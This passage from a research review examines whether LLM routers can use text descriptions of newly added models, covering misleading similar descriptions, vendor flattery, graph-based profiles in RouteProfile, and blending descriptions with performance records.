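The single-model scores come from a different set of test questions, so gaps of a few points are uncertain. Still, the old router seems to have done better than chance but no better than sending every question to Gemini-2.5-Pro. That would have cost more, but Huang and colleagues had set the router to ignore cost in this test.

The costs also suggest that the retrained router went wrong by using Gemini-2.5-Pro more often. That model was by far the most expensive of the three replacements, and the retrained router cost 2.4 times as much to run as the old one, although extra calls per query could also explain some of the difference.

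The old router may have favoured Qwen3-235B because its description closely resembles that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the models the router had used most before. Both descriptions open with the same developer, design and size, and differ mainly in whether the model reasons at length before answering. On GPQA, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 80% alone and Qwen3-235B scored 55%. A text encoder that places the two descriptions close together would lead the router to treat the much weaker model like the stronger one. The old router's GPQA score was below what Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude-Sonnet-4 achieved alone on the other test set, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

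Other routers also tend to favour generally strong models over the best match for a query. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that learned routers chose the top-ranked model far more often than the others, and that their choices changed little on hard queries. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. None beat a random mixture of two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and one fell 10.5 points short. Wang and colleagues also found that the models specialised too little for a router to exploit. Adding a new expert is therefore a poor test of whether a router matches experts to queries, unless researchers also compare the router with simple rules such as a random mixture.

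### Shuffled, false and flattering descriptions

Researchers can test whether a router uses the content of a description by swapping the new experts' descriptions. If accuracy stays the same, the router isn't using the differences between them. Researchers could also describe a weak model as excellent and count the queries the router sends it. Neither Zhang, Feng and You nor Huang and colleagues report such a test, or compare a vendor's description with a neutral one.

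Related work suggests that written descriptions can be a poor guide to performance. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a software tool's description led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use it up to ten times as often, although the tool itself had not changed. In *AgentSearchBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding AI agents, search methods that matched documentation to a task ranked many high-performing agents too low. The selector faces the same problem of judging performance from text, although it chooses among candidate models rather than tools or agents.

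Vendors have a motive to flatter their models. In Router-R1's descriptions, which derive from model cards, two of the original six models are "cutting-edge" and a third is "state-of-the-art". Such praise does little to distinguish models if nearly all of them receive it.

*RouteProfile* (Xu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested routing from public information on 600 queries and eight candidate models. A router that matched queries to plain-text descriptions of the models scored 0.532, compared with 0.508 for random choice and 0.547 for always using the best single model. These results come from single runs, so the gap between 0.532 and 0.547 may be noise, but there is no sign that plain-text descriptions were enough to beat the best single model.

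They then trained two routers on seven models and added Mistral-Small-24B without retraining. With a plain-text description of the new model, neither router sent it any query that it answered correctly. RLCascadeRouter, by contrast, sent nearly every query to its newly added models. How much a router uses a new model thus seems to depend heavily on the router's design, as well as on the model's merits.

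Descriptions worked better when Xu and colleagues connected them in a graph. Each model is linked to its family and to the benchmarks on which it has published scores, and each benchmark is linked to a subject such as mathematics. Repeated averaging along these links lets a new model's profile draw on the results of related models. With one such profile, the new model received and correctly answered 27% of queries under one router and 41% under the other, and average scores rose from 0.532 to 0.624 and 0.613, respectively. The share of queries sent to the new model and answered correctly still rewards heavy use, because a router that sent it every query would score the model's own accuracy.

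Adding the model's family to benchmark scores helped in all three graph designs that Xu and colleagues compared, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. The two Qwen models show the risk of relying on family. Xu and colleagues also warn that developers choose which benchmarks to report and how to run them, so even a numerical profile can reflect a vendor's bias.

### From a description to a record

Written descriptions and demonstrations provide different information. A model card can list the model's price, the languages it covers and the longest input it accepts, which eight short answers would not show. A certificate can show that a radiologist trained in chest imaging. Neither document shows how often the new model or clinician is right on a developer's or hospital's own cases.

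A hospital could use the description as a starting estimate and rely more on the newcomer's record as it grows, much as with a radiologist's self-assessed accuracy. In the earlier population, mean accuracy is 80% and the correlation between metadata and accuracy is 0.5. A newcomer whose metadata score is one standard deviation above average gets a starting estimate of 85%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. A Beta distribution with this mean and spread has a total strength of 16, so the description counts as much as 16 demonstrations.

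Suppose the new radiologist is right 65% of the time and the classifier is 78% confident. The system wrongly defers at first. Its average estimate of the radiologist's accuracy falls to 80% after five demonstrations and below 78% after nine. If the hospital had trusted the metadata completely, the system would have kept making this mistake for as long as the radiologist stayed.

A developer can run a new language model on sample prompts the same day, and Lai and Ye's frozen router made good use of just eight scored answers. A description of a model's skills therefore matters mainly when there are no prompts with reliable reference answers. A clinician needs about an hour to read a full context set, so a good description would be more useful to a hospital, but evidence on descriptions of clinicians is missing.

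A router that takes both kinds of input must also learn when to rely on each. RLCascadeRouter's performance statistics include the number of observations behind them, so its network could learn to rely on the text when that number is zero. Developers could train it to do this by sometimes hiding the statistics, much as they could hide context sets. They could also include some exaggerated descriptions in training, so that the router learns to give less weight to praise when a model's answers contradict it.
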